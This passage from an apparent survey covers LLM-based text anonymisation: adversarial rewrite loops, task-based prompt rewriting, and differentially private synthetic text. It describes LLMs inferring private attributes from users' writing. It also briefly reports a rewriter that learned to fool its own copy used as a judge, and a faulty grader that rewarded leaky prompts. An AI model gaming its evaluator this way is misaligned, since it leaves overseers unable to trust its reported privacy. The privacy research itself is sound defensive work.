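After a commercial masking tool from Microsoft had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got the writer's location right about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent. The tool helped most when writers had stated a fact outright. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the labels that the researchers rated easiest, but by only 8 on the hardest.

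Careful human readers inferred the labels, and the writers never confirmed them. The 85.5 percent figure therefore shows that a model can cheaply match a careful reader. It may overstate how often the model was right about the writer, and it leaves out anything the model inferred correctly but the labellers missed.

### Guess, explain, rewrite

In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues used the same attack to guide a rewriter. Their method, adversarial anonymisation, repeats three steps:

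1. An attacker model reads the current text, guesses each attribute on a list, and explains which clues it used.
2. A rewriter model receives the text and the explanation, and removes those clues or makes them vaguer.
3. The attacker tries again on the new version, without seeing the earlier ones.

The loop ends when the attacker can no longer infer anything on the list, or after a fixed number of rounds. The explanations greatly improve privacy. Without them, GPT-4 achieved less privacy in five rounds of rewriting than the full loop did in two.

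One synthetic example is a comment from 2014 by a 45-year-old. The writer teases someone who graduated in 1998 about the Spice Girls, then recalls their own school days in Texas, with teased bangs, neon windbreakers and shoulder pads. They describe themselves in the late 80s as a brunette, "less-talented Madonna". The attacker counts forward from the late 1980s and guesses an age of 43, 44 or 45.

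In the first round, the rewriter changes the graduation year to "back then", Madonna to a "pop icon" and the late 80s to "my youth". It also removes Texas and the hair colour, even though neither gives a clue to the writer's age. But it leaves in the Spice Girls, windbreakers and shoulder pads. The attacker notes that the writer seems to have left school before the Spice Girls were famous, and guesses 38, 40 or 42.

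In the second round, the Spice Girls become "popular bands" and the big hair becomes "a certain style". The attacker now relies on the windbreakers and shoulder pads, and guesses 42, 45 or 48. Its first guess is closer to the truth than it was a round earlier, although the text contains fewer clues. A poor guess can be bad luck, so it doesn't prove that the clues are gone.

A third round replaces the clothes with "certain fashion choices", and the guesses drop to 28, 32 and 35. The comment is still cheerful, but readers can no longer tell that the writer was making fun of shoulder pads.

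For the main test, Staab and colleagues used 426 of the real Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the attacker. It guessed 86.7 percent of attributes correctly from the originals and 66.3 percent after Microsoft's masking. When GPT-4 also did the rewriting, it guessed 45.3 percent correctly after three rounds and 41.6 percent after five. Their utility score averaged GPT-4's ratings for readability and meaning with a measure of word overlap. Even after five rounds, the rewritten text scored higher than the masked text. An ordinary paraphrasing model reduced utility far more and barely improved privacy.

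The loop was best at hiding the most specific facts. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 24.6 percent after masking, but it still named the right country 46 percent of the time. Some of those correct guesses probably reveal little, since "United States" is a likely answer for any English-speaking Reddit user. When asked, the attacker also more often labeled its guesses as based on stereotypes rather than evidence in the text.

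Fifty people then rated a sample of synthetic texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loop's rewrites scored 0.93 for whether the raters would use them in an online conversation, and masked texts scored 0.37. The masked texts had rows of asterisks in place of words, so they were easy to outscore. The raters' scores for meaning are more informative. They fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

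### Running the loop on the user's device

This version of the loop requires the user to send the original text to OpenAI, as DP-Prompt with GPT-3.5 does. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did almost as well, but few people own a computer that can run it. Later researchers have tried to make the loop work with models about a tenth of that size.

Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) trained a small model called SEAL on records of GPT-4o running the loop. SEAL first learns to rewrite, attack and judge by imitating those records, then learns from pairs of rewrites to favour the one GPT-4o scored higher. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, keep the first stage but replace the second with reinforcement learning, which lets the model improve on its own attempts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model writes eight versions of each text. A frozen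 copy of the model attacks and rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely.

Privacy makes up 90 percent of the GRASP reward and utility 10 percent. A rewrite gets a flat penalty if its utility is below a minimum, or if it is less than half or more than twice the length of the original. Without the length rule, the model learned to produce almost empty texts, which leak nothing.

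The test used 723 synthetic comments by invented people who were not in the model's training data. GLM-5, a much larger model, acted as the attacker and also rated the rewrites for meaning, readability and the absence of invented content. The utility score was the average of these three ratings.

| Version | Attributes guessed | Utility | Meaning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 62.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
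| Loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| SEAL, best balance | 26.2% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The "best balance" is the round where the percentage fall in correct guesses most exceeds the percentage loss of utility. On this measure GRASP is only slightly ahead of SEAL. Its lead on privacy grows if it keeps rewriting, but the last column shows how much is lost. Readability stays at 0.98 even in the most private version, so the average hides how much meaning is lost. On 500 harder texts, with the clues spread through a narrative, the loop with Gemini had a slightly better balance than GRASP, which again hid more but kept less.

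Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh illustrate the difference with the comment "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", written by someone on a low income. SEAL rewrites it to say that "a significant amount of funds" is going to "a particular area". GRASP rewrites it as "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live". Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh count GRASP's version as a success because it is natural and no longer suggests a low income. It also turns a complaint about the writer's own life into a general remark about housing.

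Across the whole test, GRASP hardly hid income. GLM-5 guessed it correctly 56 percent of the time from the original comments and 54 percent from the most private rewrites. This may be partly because income has few categories, so a guess is often right by chance.

*Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when a small model runs the loop without special training. It found that the attacker often reports clues that aren't there or exaggerates trivial ones, and the rewriter then deletes the supposed clues. In one example, a data scientist in Dublin jokes that their sitting room looks like NASA's control centre. After the loop, the joke reads "the space I'm in now closely resembles a space".

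The proposed remedy, RLAA, adds a third role, the arbitrator. The same small model checks whether the text really supports each of the attacker's guesses, which should be easier than making the guesses. It rates the support as high, medium, low or invalid. In the main setting, the rewriter acts only on guesses rated high or medium, and the process stops when none are left. This time, the rewritten text says the sitting room "closely resembles a control centre" and keeps the question about plants.

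Duan and colleagues tested RLAA on 525 synthetic Reddit conversations, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as both attacker and judge. The arbitrator raised utility, measured by the same three ratings that GLM-5 gave, from 0.73 to 0.88. The attacker's success rate rose slightly, from 19.5 to 21.3 percent, but was still below the 44.4 percent it reached on the original text. Five human judges preferred RLAA's text to the plain loop's text 88 percent of the time.

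The arbitrator is still over-cautious. Human annotators checked its decisions when it ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It had accepted 95 percent of the genuine leaks, but only 58 percent of the suspected leaks it accepted were genuine, so RLAA still deletes a good deal of text that reveals nothing.

Duan and colleagues also retested SEAL and gave it a utility score of 0.46, far below the 0.79 in the table above. The texts, the judge and probably the number of rounds were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that utility scores from different papers are hardly comparable.

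### Fitting the rewrite to its use

A general rating for meaning doesn't show whether a text is still useful for a particular task. RUPTA, which Yang, Zhu and Gurevych published in 2025, adds a model that checks how well each rewrite serves that task. In its test on short biographies of notable people, the attacker proposes three names for the subject, and utility is how often a classifier can still identify the person's occupation.

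Loiseau and colleagues reran this test with GPT-5 as the rewriter and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the evaluator. With RUPTA, the attacker failed to name the person 74 percent of the time, and the classifier got the occupation right 98.3 percent of the time. With the ordinary loop, the attacker failed 78 percent of the time and the classifier was right 92.1 percent of the time. RUPTA therefore provided slightly less privacy but kept the occupation clearer, which is a sensible trade only if the recipient needs the occupation.

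Loiseau and colleagues wanted a method that could be adapted to any such need. They leave the rewriter model unchanged and search for better prompts. A model starts with a one-line prompt, tries it on some of 111 training examples, and revises it using the scores and feedback. The search keeps prompts that combine privacy and utility well, checks them on another 111 examples, and ends after 1,500 model runs. Users can then choose from several prompts, which range from more protective to more faithful.

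They tried this on five kinds of text, each with its own tests. The last column gives the scores out of 100 for Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters:

| Text | Privacy test | Utility test | Privacy / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Attacker cannot name the person | Occupation still clear | 65.5 / 100 |
| Synthetic Reddit comments | Attacker gets the attribute wrong | Word overlap with original | 22.5 / 94.4 |
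| European court cases | Marked sensitive passages are gone | Similar meaning | 92.3 / 56.2 |
| Prompts to ChatGPT | Names, addresses and so on are gone | Quality of the answer | 98.0 / 79.3 |
| Medical exam cases | Writing style has changed | Correct diagnosis | 24.6 / 45.9 |

The prompts to ChatGPT are closest to the warehouse worker's situation. Their excellent-looking result comes from a privacy test that counts only explicit identifiers, so it would miss the separation that "every other week" suggests.

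On the Reddit comments, the attacker still succeeded more than three-quarters of the time, whereas the GPT-5 loop had cut its success to 36 percent. The danger in the method is that the search mostly maximized the average of privacy and utility, and a nearly unchanged comment scores high on word overlap. Someone who cares more about privacy would need to weight the two scores differently or set a minimum for privacy, and Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge that they tried neither.

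At its best, though, the optimised prompt produces very precise edits. One comment recommended cooking on Sundays to save time on busy "uni days", which revealed that the writer had been to university. Qwen3 changed this to "weekdays" and changed little else. Two other models wrote "school days" and "academic days", and the attacker still guessed the writer's education.

### How much an attacker's failure proves

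A text leaks a fact if an attacker can guess it from evidence in the text. When one attacker fails, a better one may still succeed, so the measured leakage is a lower bound. In *Stop Tracking Me!* (2026), Yan, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite synthetic comments using the loop, then set seven models to attack the results. The weakest, a small DeepSeek model, guessed 27 percent of the attributes, and the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, guessed 44 percent. Testing with only the DeepSeek model would have made the same text look much better protected.

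The tests by Staab and colleagues and by Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh were also lenient because their attackers had no training on rewritten text, although such training had helped attackers a great deal against DP-Prompt. Both teams tested only attribute inference, but independent researchers have since attempted re-identification on text produced by this method.

Supporters of the method don't claim that it guarantees privacy. Staab and colleagues say such a guarantee would be "paradigm-shifting", but note that guarantees against every attacker have been hard to achieve even for simple tables of data. They also argue that better models make better rewriters as well as better attackers, and in their tests each larger model in the Qwen family beat the smaller ones at rewriting. That is reassuring for someone about to post a comment, but better rewriters don't protect a comment posted in 2024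 from better attackers.

A second weakness is that the same model is often used in several roles. In the main experiment by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 was the rewriter, the attacker and one of the judges of utility. If GPT-4 misses a clue while rewriting, it may well miss it again while attacking. To check this, they repeated the final attack with Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. The results agreed closely for the first four rounds, but in the fifth, GPT-4's attack overestimated the privacy of its own rewrites by about 4 percentage points. This bias was much smaller than the improvement over masking.

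The risk should be greater when a model trains against a copy of itself, because it can learn to exploit the copy's weaknesses. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh say that when they penalised only correct guesses, the model disguised clues just enough to mislead its copy, but GLM-5 still guessed correctly. GRASP therefore penalises any confident guess, right or wrong.

Their evidence for this is thin. They report that GLM-5 guessed 43.0 percent of attributes in the harder texts under the faulty reward and 37.7 percent under the final one, but the 43.0 percent was measured after two rounds of rewriting and the 37.7 percent after three. After three rounds under each reward, the figures are 39.5 and 37.7 percent.

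They also repeated the comparison between GRASP and SEAL with two other models as attacker and judge, and GRASP did better each time. Duan and colleagues did the same for RLAA with GPT-4o, and RLAA again kept the most utility of the local methods. These checks make the rankings more credible than the scores, which changed with the model. For example, the plain loop's utility was 0.73 with DeepSeek but 0.61 with GPT-4o.

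The third objection is that the loop protects only the attributes on its list, and epilepsy is not one of the usual eight. Given the warehouse worker's prompt, the loop would probably blur the night shifts and the alternate weeks with Nadia, which hint at occupation and relationship status, but it could leave the diagnosis in.

Supporters reply that users can change the list of attributes to hide. Duan and colleagues ran RLAA on 885 real posts that disclosed health conditions, and it reduced the attacker's success at naming the condition from 49 to 11 percent. A prompt-based method can cover a new attribute with an extra line of instructions, whereas GRASP would need new training data, as its designers acknowledge.

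However, adding health to the list would make the rewriter remove the mention of epilepsy, which is what the worker is asking about. The attacker can show which words reveal a fact, but not whether the answer depends on that fact. Some researchers therefore tell the rewriter what the user is trying to do.

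## The case for sending only what the task needs

A masking tool and a simulated attacker both work from a list of sensitive facts. Supporters of task-based rewriting reject the list because they think no detail is sensitive or harmless in itself. Huang and colleagues give the example of someone with a peanut allergy. The allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks, where leaving it out could be dangerous, but not in a request for a Python script that renames files. Any tool that treats health information the same way in both requests will handle one of them incorrectly.

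Sending only what the task needs also gives users some privacy without making the answer worse, because people often type details that have no bearing on it. Adding noise damages the whole text, and blurring every clue removes some that matter. The details the task needs remain exposed, but the user gets a better answer than with either of those methods.

### From contextual integrity to task need

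The idea comes from contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to the theory, people have privacy when information about them flows in ways that fit the setting and purpose for which they shared it. Five parameters describe any such flow:

- Sender: who passes the information on.
- Recipient: who gets it.
- Subject: whom it is about.
- Information type: for example, a diagnosis or a salary.
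- Transmission principle: the condition on which it flows, such as confidentiality.

Suppose the warehouse worker describes a seizure to a neurologist. The worker is both sender and subject, the neurologist is the recipient, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the neurologist then tells the warehouse manager about the seizure, the subject and the information are the same, but the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

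*AirGapAgent* (2024) applied the theory to AI assistants that act for a user. An assistant that books a restaurant may pass on the user's name, phone number and allergies, but should withhold other health conditions.

Researchers have reduced the theory to a single test for prompts, where the sender is always the user and the recipient is always the remote model. Huang and colleagues use task necessity as the transmission principle, so the rewriter forwards a detail if and only if the remote model needs it to help. Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same rule in *Protecting Users From Themselves*. They chose it because working out a society's privacy norms is an open problem, and the norms keep changing.

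The test is practical, but it leaves out much of the theory. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, object that researchers often reduce contextual integrity to data minimisation, the principle that organisations should collect only the personal data they need. One of their imaginary users, Avery, wants a marathon training plan and worries that the provider will sell the chat history to advertisers. The plan depends on Avery's diet and fitness, so a rewriter that tests only for need would send the details an advertiser wants. The full theory also covers what the provider may do with those details.

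### PAPILLON

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that later researchers use as a point of comparison. A trusted local model writes a less revealing prompt, a stronger remote model answers it, and the local model merges that answer with the original request.

The local model can restore details at the end, so its prompt to the remote model can leave out a good deal. When one user wanted a formal email about a job application to a named company, the local model sent a request for an email to the human resources department of "a company", and could fill in the name afterwards. But the prompt can also leave out too much. When another user pasted in a text message about a customer's clothes and asked for a paraphrase, the local model sent a request to paraphrase a message about "a customer's attire and a suit for sale" without including the message.

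To test the system, Li, Raghuram and colleagues compiled PUPA, a set of 901 real prompts that contain an average of about three personal details each. The prompts come from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations and concern job and visa applications, financial and company matters, and quoted emails. The researchers tested the system on 237 prompts and kept the other 664 for development.

Leakage is the average share of a prompt's listed personal details that reach the remote model. Quality is the share of prompts for which a judge model rated the final reply at least as good as the one ChatGPT originally gave. An automatic search then revised the local model's instructions to raise quality and lower leakage. These were the results in 2024, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one:

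| Method | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model, original prompt | 88.2 | 100 |
| Remote model, redacted prompt | 77.2 | 0 |
| Local model alone | 81.5 | Nothing sent |
| PAPILLON, first instructions | 71.8 | 17.4 |
| PAPILLON, improved instructions | 85.5 | 7.5 |

PAPILLON kept nearly all the quality of the unprotected prompt and clearly beat redaction. But the local model scored 81.5 without sending anything, so the remote model added only 4 points, or about ten of the 237 prompts. With its first instructions, PAPILLON scored lower than the local model alone. The judge is also too rough for small differences to mean much, since human raters agreed with its verdict on 34 of 50 pairs of replies.

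The leakage score covers only explicit identifiers, such as names and companies. Li, Raghuram and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions and sexual preferences are private too, but say they are harder to extract.

### Sorting needed details from the rest

Ngong and colleagues have the local model directly assess which details a task needs. It identifies the subject area and the task, such as getting medical advice. It then lists the sensitive details, sorts them into essential and non-essential, and rewrites the prompt to remove the non-essential ones or make them vaguer. The user can accept the new version, edit it or go back to the original. In a stricter variant, the user names types of information that the model should always treat as non-essential.

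To estimate how often people overshare, the researchers took 11,305 single-message conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A much larger model flagged about 8,000 as possible violations. In 2,849 conversations, or 25.2 percent of the full set, the model could identify the main purpose and separate the sensitive details the task needed from those it didn't. One person asked for the most likely good and bad outcomes of a run, and gave the time, the place and the names of two companions. The 25.2 percent figure is a rough estimate of how common oversharing is, because it counts only the clear cases and relies on one model's judgments, which the researchers spot-checked.

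Three local models were tested as rewriters. The larger model scored their results between 0.80 and 0.86 for privacy and between 0.83 and 0.86 for utility, out of 1. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts, the method and Presidio, a masking tool from Microsoft, both scored about 0.7 for privacy, but the method scored 1.0 for utility and Presidio 0.89. In this small test, judging what the task needed preserved more useful content than masking did, but gave about the same privacy.

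In a separate evaluation, 24 people read 20 prompts each, and 76 percent preferred the rewritten versions, although the reported percentages fit 21 respondents better than 24. The participants compared prompts rather than the answers they produced, and someone who prefers a tidier prompt may still get a worse answer from it.

The paper's main example shows how easily a rewriter can misjudge what a task needs. Jane, a single parent of two recently diagnosed with diabetes, asks for affordable treatment options. The rewriter treats "affordable" as a non-essential financial detail and asks only about "treatment options for diabetes". The remote model may then recommend something Jane can't pay for.

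Another user wanted a rhyming Valentine's poem for their wife, Gili. The rewrite asked for a funny, romantic poem "for Gili" and left out the rhymes, the marriage and Valentine's Day. It received the highest possible privacy score even though it kept her name, which a local model could easily have added to the finished poem.

Ngong and colleagues also say that the method may not suit translation and other tasks that depend on the exact text. It has trouble when a conversation's purpose shifts, because what counts as essential then changes.

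### Choosing how to rewrite and what to send

Once a rewriter has found a sensitive detail, it has to choose whether to delete it or make it vaguer. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a search problem. The user describes what to keep private, and the system finds the matching parts of the text. For each part, a local model tries both options, and a second model scores the results. The search tries high-scoring options more often but still tries the others. It moves on to the next part when a version scores high enough or the attempts run out.

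They tested this on chat messages by speakers with short written profiles. The rewrites scored 93 out of 100 on an automatic measure of whether the profile facts could still be inferred, and 74 for word overlap with human rewrites. However, the search follows the user's list of private facts and doesn't check whether the task needs them.

Ryu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *P2Skill*, add the option of keeping a request on the device. Their small local model follows four sets of written instructions, which they call skills:

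1. Split the request into separate tasks and flag any that contain personal information.
2. Judge whether the local model can handle each task.
3. Paraphrase flagged tasks before they go to the cloud.
4. Combine the answers and put the real names back.

Unflagged tasks can go to the cloud unchanged. Flagged tasks stay on the device if the local model can handle them, or if the paraphrase still contains a recognisable pattern such as a phone number. Other flagged tasks go to the cloud as paraphrases.

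Three invented prompts show possible outcomes. In the first, a user asked about the symptoms of a seven-year-old called Mia. The paraphrase removed her name, which was put back in the final answer. In the second, the local model failed to flag the name of a patient called Lily, so it went to the cloud. In the third, a bank customer wanted help disputing a $34 restaurant charge. The paraphrase changed Cleveland to "a major Midwestern city" but kept the last four digits of the card. The finished email needs those digits, but the local model can add them later, so there was no need to send them to the remote model.

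Ryu and colleagues then tested several methods on 600 PUPA prompts, with GPT-4o as the remote model. P2Skill leaked least with a small version of Google's Gemma 4 as the local model:

| Method | Identifiers sent | Replies at least as good as GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 alone | None | 87.7% |
| P2Skill | 15.6% | 69.0% |
| Presidio with a second masking tool | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| PAPILLON, 2024 instructions | 28.7% | 85.7% |
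| PAPILLON, instructions retuned for Gemma 4 | 78.8% | 87.0% |

The last row reflects a fault in PAPILLON's tuning script. The script counts a leak only when the judge's reply begins with "yes", but thousands of replies began by repeating the question. As a result, the script chose instructions that copied about three-quarters of the personal details into the prompt. The row for the 2024 instructions is a fairer measure of how PAPILLON performs with a newer local model.

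The first row is a bigger problem for the whole approach, because Gemma 4 alone gave good replies more often than P2Skill did and sent nothing. P2Skill returned no answer to 60 of the prompts, but even if Gemma's answers replaced those blanks, P2Skill's score would rise only to 78.5 percent. A second judge, a Claude model, also preferred Gemma alone on a sample of the prompts.

Ryu and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which kept a prompt on the device if it contained a flagged task and sent all other prompts unchanged. It did better than P2Skill on a combined score for privacy and quality, which suggests that paraphrasing and reassembling lose useful information.

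This doesn't show that remote models are unnecessary, because the PUPA prompts weren't chosen to be too hard for a small model. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so a current remote model would probably add more. But a fair test of any rewriter should include the local model's own answer, because a user who can run the rewriter can usually get that answer too.

### Letting the user decide

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser extension that highlights personal details in a message before the user sends it to ChatGPT. The user decides whether to replace each detail with a placeholder such as "NAME1", replace it with a vaguer phrase, or leave it unchanged. If ChatGPT's reply contains a placeholder, the extension shows the original text in its place.

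Other tools also act before a message is sent. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes Casper, which automatically replaces identifiers and warns about sensitive topics. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) explores a panel that appears when users try to send a message and is meant to teach them about privacy as they chat.

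Twelve ChatGPT users tried Rescriber on their own prompts and on invented ones, and 84 percent of their attempts led to a satisfactory reply. They could also reject bad suggestions. One participant accepted "a city in NY" for Yonkers because it still produced useful local recommendations, while another turned down "State Park" for "downtown Troy". But users couldn't always predict what the task needed. One woman expected less thorough feedback after removing some health information, but she found the reply much the same.

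Users also depend on the tool to find the details. In a test on 240 texts, Rescriber found 88 percent of the personal details with GPT-4o, but only 63 percent with a Llama 3 model small enough to run on a personal computer. In the user study, people removed an average of 8.0 details per satisfactory attempt with GPT-4o and 4.1 with Llama, yet their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly.

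Twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference in ratings, but the result is worrying because users may not notice what a tool has missed. One participant who did notice said the tool "loses all of its reputability with me right away". The more thorough version also sends the original message to OpenAI, as DP-Prompt with GPT-3.5 did.

Ganesh and colleagues say that a setting between more privacy and more usefulness gives users of such tools only illusory control, because the risk of revealing a detail depends on the context. They also warn that people who feel protected may share more than they would have without the tool.

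### Judging need before there is an answer

A rewriter, whether a person or a model, has to decide which facts matter before seeing the answer. People turn to the remote model because they don't know the answer, and the local model usually has less knowledge than the remote one. The warehouse worker's question is about epilepsy and shifts, so a rewriter would probably delete the mention of the six-year-old who stays every other week. But a good adviser might suggest asking for day shifts because of childcare, without mentioning the diagnosis. The remote model is unlikely to suggest this if the prompt leaves out the child.

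The device could start with a minimal prompt and add details in response to the remote model's follow-up questions. That would work for obvious gaps, such as which country's employment law applies, but less well for a fact whose relevance nobody has noticed, and every extra message gives the provider more to piece together. The approach also assumes that the task itself isn't secret.

The rewriter receives the user's full text, so the user has to trust it completely. Running it on the user's own device removes the need to trust another company with the text, but the model also has to be good at removing sensitive details, and small models vary widely in this. On a set of invented medical and banking prompts, P2Skill sent none of the marked names and card digits with Gemma 4, and 66 percent of them with Llama 3.2. Instructions that work on one model may also fail on another. When Qwen3.5 followed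 the instructions written for Gemma 4, it would have sent 54 percent of the identifiers in the PUPA prompts, compared with 27 percent under its own instructions.

None of these systems has a formal privacy bound, as their designers acknowledge. Li, Raghuram and colleagues suggest differential privacy for future work, but it would be hard to combine with a rule that some sensitive facts must be sent unchanged. A bound could cover the details that the rewriter removes, but strongly protecting a fact the task needs, such as the epilepsy, would make the answer less useful.

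## The case against relying on rewritten text

A rewriter works on a piece of text with a beginning and an end. Sceptics argue that private information has no such boundaries, so no procedure can determine what to remove. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about the text that companies use to train language models. The argument applies with little change to a model that rewrites a user's prompt.

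### Secrets without borders

In the paper's main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie the news. If Alice's message is deleted, Bob's question still reveals the divorce. Even deleting their whole conversation leaves the news in Bob's conversation with Charlie, which Alice was never part of.

A filter can miss even a secret with a fixed format, because people write things like "the first 2 digits are two two". Whether a fact is secret also depends on the setting, as the theory of contextual integrity holds. The text often lacks the information needed to judge this, so a careful human would fail too.

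Many secrets also belong to someone other than the writer. Brown and colleagues found an email in which an Enron employee gave their wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. Similarly, the warehouse worker's prompt reveals a custody arrangement that also concerns Nadia and her other parent. A tool that asks the worker to approve a rewrite has no way to get approval from Nadia or her other parent.

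Critics conclude that a filter will either leave too much in or remove nearly everything. If it removes the diagnosis, the shifts, the employer and the child from a worker's prompt, all that remains is "Do I have to tell my manager?", which nobody can answer without those details.

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to define what is sensitive, but someone must still choose the unit to protect. Protecting single words or sentences hides little beyond secrets like passwords, and even protecting everything Alice wrote doesn't cover what Bob wrote about her. The guarantee also weakens as more people share a secret, because a bound of ε for one person becomes kε for k people. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers in confidence for over a year. If each had a guarantee of ε = 1, the bound on how much their shared secret could change the probability of an output would be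 a factor of e^300, which is no protection.

Part of this argument is out of date, because current language models easily connect a question about custody with a divorce, which seemed unlikely in 2022. But even a better model can't determine who has already heard about the divorce, or whether Alice would mind. Brown and colleagues also concede that filters work for phone numbers and similar details, and that any protection is better than none for an individual user. Their argument is therefore a reason not to promise privacy based on a rewrite, but it gives the worker no reason to send the original instead.

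### Keeping the original out of reach

The simplest alternative is for the user to download a model and run it entirely on their own device, so that no message goes to a provider. Brown and colleagues favour a version in which developers train a model only on text meant for the public, then each user's device adapts a private copy to that user's writing.

If a local model answers the request, nobody has to decide which words are sensitive, but the answer is only as good as that model. It may be good enough for everyday requests, since Gemma 4 did well on the PUPA prompts on its own. But the strongest models are far too large for a laptop or phone, and a local model that searches the web still sends part of the question to a search engine.

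Protected hardware lets a large model read the original on a server without letting the server's owner read it. The processor encrypts the memory that a program uses, so that the operating system and the company's staff see only scrambled data. The exchange then works as follows:

1. The user's device asks the server to prove which software it is running.
2. The server's chip signs a description of that software with a key built into the hardware. This step is called attestation.
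3. The device checks the description against a list of approved versions, and encrypts the message so that only the approved software can read it.
4. The model answers inside the protected memory, encrypts the reply and deletes the message.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works similarly. An iPhone sends a request only after verifying that the server is running software Apple has published for inspection.

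### Protecting a whole collection

When the recipient is an analyst or the reader of a dataset, the data holder can keep the originals and publish only what many of the texts have in common. Brown and colleagues do not endorse this remedy, because information shared by many people, even 300 journalists, can still be secret. Its supporters are mostly differential privacy researchers, who favor it because it needs much less noise.

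Suppose that 500 of 10,000 users have asked about disclosing an illness at work, and an analyst wants to know the number. If each user answered by the coin-flip method, with an ε of about 1.1, the estimate would typically be off by about 90. If a trusted party counted the true answers and added noise once, at the same ε, the estimate would typically be off by only about 1.3, because the noise has to hide only one person's contribution to the total. The United States census uses this central form of DP for its published tables.

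The protected unit is also easy to define here, because a collection already consists of separate records or people. Researchers have three main ways to use this for text.

#### Private fine-tuning

In the first, the data holder trains a language model on the private texts and lets it write new ones. Each training step goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch of private texts.
2. For each text, compute its gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the model's weights so that it would be more likely to write that text.
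3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C until its length is C.
4. Add the gradients together, add random noise, and adjust the weights accordingly.

If gᵢ is the gradient of text i, the noisy sum is

Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I)

where the second term is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every entry. Adding or removing one text moves the sum by at most C, and the noise is large enough to hide a move of that size. The privacy loss accumulates over the steps, but more slowly because each text is absent from most batches. By the post-processing property, the finished model can then write any number of texts at no further cost in privacy.

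The noise stays the same size however many texts are in the batch, so it matters less in larger batches. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) used batches 16 times larger than in ordinary training and about 5.3 times as much computation. *DP-SelFT* (2026) notes that such demands make the method resource-intensive for large models.

#### Private evolution

Private evolution needs no training. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes the version for text:

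1. A language model writes a set of candidate texts from a prompt that contains no private data.
2. Software converts the candidates and the private texts into embeddings, and each private text casts a vote for the candidate nearest to it.
3. The data holder adds noise to the vote counts.
4. The model paraphrases the candidates with the most votes, and the next round begins with these new versions.

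The model never sees a private text and paraphrases only text that a model invented. Removing one private text changes one count by 1, which is easy to hide with noise. The amount of noise needed still depends on the protected unit. *InvisibleInk* (2025) explains that two counts can change if the guarantee compares the data with a version where a blank record replaces the text. The distance between the two sets of counts is then √2 instead of 1, so the same guarantee needs about 41 percent more noise.

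Each round should bring the synthetic texts closer to the private ones, a process that *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) treats as a clustering problem. But voting can only select from the available candidates. *MAPLE* (2026) points out that the method struggles when the private texts are unlike anything the model writes at the start.

In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by training the model to write texts that score well. They replaced the votes with similarity scores, capped the scores and added noise, and used the result as the reward. The model still never reads a private text. They then trained GPT-2 on 2,000 synthetic chat logs and measured how often it predicted the next token in real ones. At ε = 1, GPT-2 was right 45.0 percent of the time with their method, 43.5 percent with private evolution, and 33.0 percent with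 texts from a model that had no private guidance. On BBC news articles, private evolution did slightly worse than no guidance.

#### Private prediction

Private prediction adds the noise while the model is writing. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use it in *Data-Adaptive Differentially Private Prompt Synthesis for In-Context Learning* to produce a few synthetic examples for a prompt. They divide the private examples into separate groups and put each group in its own copy of a generation prompt. The model computes next-token probabilities for each copy, and the system combines them, adds noise and picks a token.

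If the text so far ends in "New York", most groups' lists will give "City" a high probability, and this doesn't depend on any single record. One record affects only one group's list, and two lists of probabilities can't be more than √2 apart in Euclidean distance, so the noise has to hide a change of at most that size. DP-Prompt has no lists from other groups to combine, because a single document determines all its scores.

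Gao and colleagues found that the lists usually agree closely, so the change they have to hide is 5 to 14 times smaller. At ε = 1, a Llama 2 model using their synthetic examples sorted news stories by topic with 65.4 percent accuracy, compared with 65.9 percent without privacy protection. But each new token uses some of the privacy budget, so the method suits a few short examples better than a large dataset.

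### What the synthetic text leaves out

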